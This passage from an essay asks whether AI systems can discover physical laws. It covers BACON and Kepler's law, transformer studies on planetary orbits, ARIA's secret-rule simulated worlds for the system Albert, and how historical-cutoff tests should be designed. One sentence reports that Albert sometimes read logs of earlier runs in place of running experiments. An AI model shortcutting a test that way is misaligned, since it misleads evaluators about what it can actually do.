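| D (Earth = 1) | 0.387 | 1 | 5.20 |
| P (years) | 0.241 | 1 | 11.86 |
| D/P | 1.61 | 1 | 0.44 |
| D²/P | 0.62 | 1 | 2.28 |
| D³/P² | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so the program tries D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies these two and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet.

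The standard objection is that people had already chosen the variables, giving the program distances and periods and leaving out the planets' colors, brightness and astrological meanings. In 1990, Yulin Qin and Simon gave the same kind of table to 14 people without saying what the numbers represented, and four of them found Kepler's law. If nearly a third of a group can do it in a laboratory session, the calculation can't have been the main obstacle for Kepler. He had to decide to compare distance with period, and to believe that a simple rule connects them.

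Later programs search through far more formulas, but *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* surveys 14 discovery systems, from BACON to recent ones, and finds that most still work with terms people supply. None of them takes a theory that already fits the data and returns a simpler one that fits just as well, which is roughly what Einstein did when he dropped the ether. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) think AI has moved in the opposite direction from human physics. People went from predicting patterns to finding laws and then principles, while AI went from programs that find equations to networks that predict very well but explain little.

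Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, showed that a network can predict planetary orbits without learning the laws that explain them. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on simulated planets orbiting their suns. It learned to predict where a planet would go next, even in solar systems it had never seen. They then trained it a little more, on a small set of examples that gave the force on the planet at each point, and had it predict the remaining forces. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should have needed very few examples, but this one predicted the forces badly. When the researchers looked for a formula that matched its predictions, they found a different and nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems.

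Its training data were not the problem. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, got a transformer to find Newton's forces in simulated orbits by making three changes:

- The first network had sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometers wide, and treated the bins as unrelated symbols. It had to learn from examples which bins were neighbors, and it learned this poorly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead.
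- Small errors then built up from one prediction to the next, so they added random noise during training to make the network more robust.
- They let the network see only the last few positions of the planet instead of its whole path.

The third change made the difference between Kepler and Newton. With a long stretch of the path in view, the network fitted an ellipse and continued it. With a short stretch it couldn't do that. In Newton's mechanics, a planet's next position is approximately

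2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × (time step)².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The network learned the rest, the acceleration, which depends only on where the planet is now.

So the first network lacked an idea, and people who knew Newton's mechanics supplied it. Their hint was small, though, because someone who had never heard of Newton could have tried a dozen different lengths of memory, and choosing the right one supplied less than four bits of information. The law that the second network found was also modest. Each simulated planet circled a fixed sun alone, so the data could not show that planets attract each other or that the same force pulls down an apple.

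### Invented worlds

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) avoids leakage by inventing the laws that the AI must discover. Its *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five simulated worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world follows about five rules unlike those on Earth. ARIA keeps these rules secret so that they don't end up in training data. An AI system called Albert has three to six instruments in each world and up to 24 hours to work out the rules by experiment. ARIA can swap the language model inside Albert to compare models.

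Albert found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the causal rules with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found all the causal rules but only two of the chemistry rules. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in any of the other three worlds. ARIA reports that scores rose sharply in the six months before June 2026.

The scoring is generous. Each model tries each world three times and only its best run counts, so a model that solved a world completely in 40% of its runs would get full marks 78% of the time. Models lose no points for wrong rules, so adding more guesses can raise the score but not lower it. ARIA found that in early trials the system sometimes read the logs of previous runs instead of doing experiments, so ARIA now keeps each run separate.

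Still, these results are among the best evidence that current AI can find laws it has never read about. They don't show that it can do so from little data, because Albert can make as many measurements as it has time for. A second ARIA test, in which Albert mixes 40 compounds to make the best possible material, comes closer to testing this because every experiment lowers Albert's score. Letting Albert write its own programs or pass general advice from one run to the next helped surprisingly little. If experiments in the five worlds also lowered the score, and human scientists explored those worlds under the same conditions, ARIA could measure how much less data a better reasoner needs.

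### What a convincing test would need

A test of headroom would need easy cases, such as Rutherford's explanation of the gold-foil experiment, as well as hard ones. If a model with a 1910 cutoff can't find that explanation, we can't learn anything from its failure to find general relativity. Testers would also want questions that no one could have answered from the evidence of the time. For example, a model with a 1930 cutoff might predict magnetic stripes on the seafloor, but if it also gave the correct width of each stripe, later information must have leaked in, because nobody had yet dated the magnetic reversals.

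Whoever writes the prompts should not know which puzzle matters. For Mercury, a fair prompt would include all four of Newcomb's discrepancies, not just the one that lasted, along with the other unsolved problems of the time. The model would then have to decide which are worth pursuing.

The testers should also count guesses. If a model offers 1,000 theories and a judge who knows the answer picks the right one, the judge has supplied about ten bits of information. It would be better to have the model give each theory a probability and score the model on those probabilities. This would also separate proposing a theory from confirming it. A good reasoner in 1888 might give general relativity a 10% chance of explaining the anomaly in Mercury's orbit and dust near the Sun a 30% chance, and both figures could be reasonable.

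Even a sensible theory can pass a bad test for the wrong reason. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives the extreme case of a theory that describes every state of a system by the number zero. Because that number never changes, the theory predicts its own future perfectly. It passed a standard check on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, though it contained no information about any of them. It always failed a second check, which tested whether it preserved chosen facts about the system. In a historical test, the equivalent of this second check would be to score a theory on measurements that scientists made after the cutoff.

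The hardest requirement is a model that reasons as well as the best current ones but has only past knowledge. There may never be enough old text to train one in the usual way. Developers might try to teach reasoning through invented worlds like ARIA's and through mathematics, neither of which contains modern physics. They would have to leave out some mathematics, such as tensor calculus for an 1888 cutoff, because it would give away part of the answer.

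Tests that use results from after a model's knowledge ends don't have this problem. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) have models propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA, and count how many exactly match these later results. They also calculate how many false claims a model makes for each discovery. If each new proposal has a 10% chance of being true, the model will make nine false claims per discovery on average.

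Researchers could do the same with bigger questions. They could ask the best models of 2026 to explain today's unexplained observations, record a probability for each answer, and seal the answers until new measurements arrive. For a puzzle like Mercury's orbit, those measurements might take decades.
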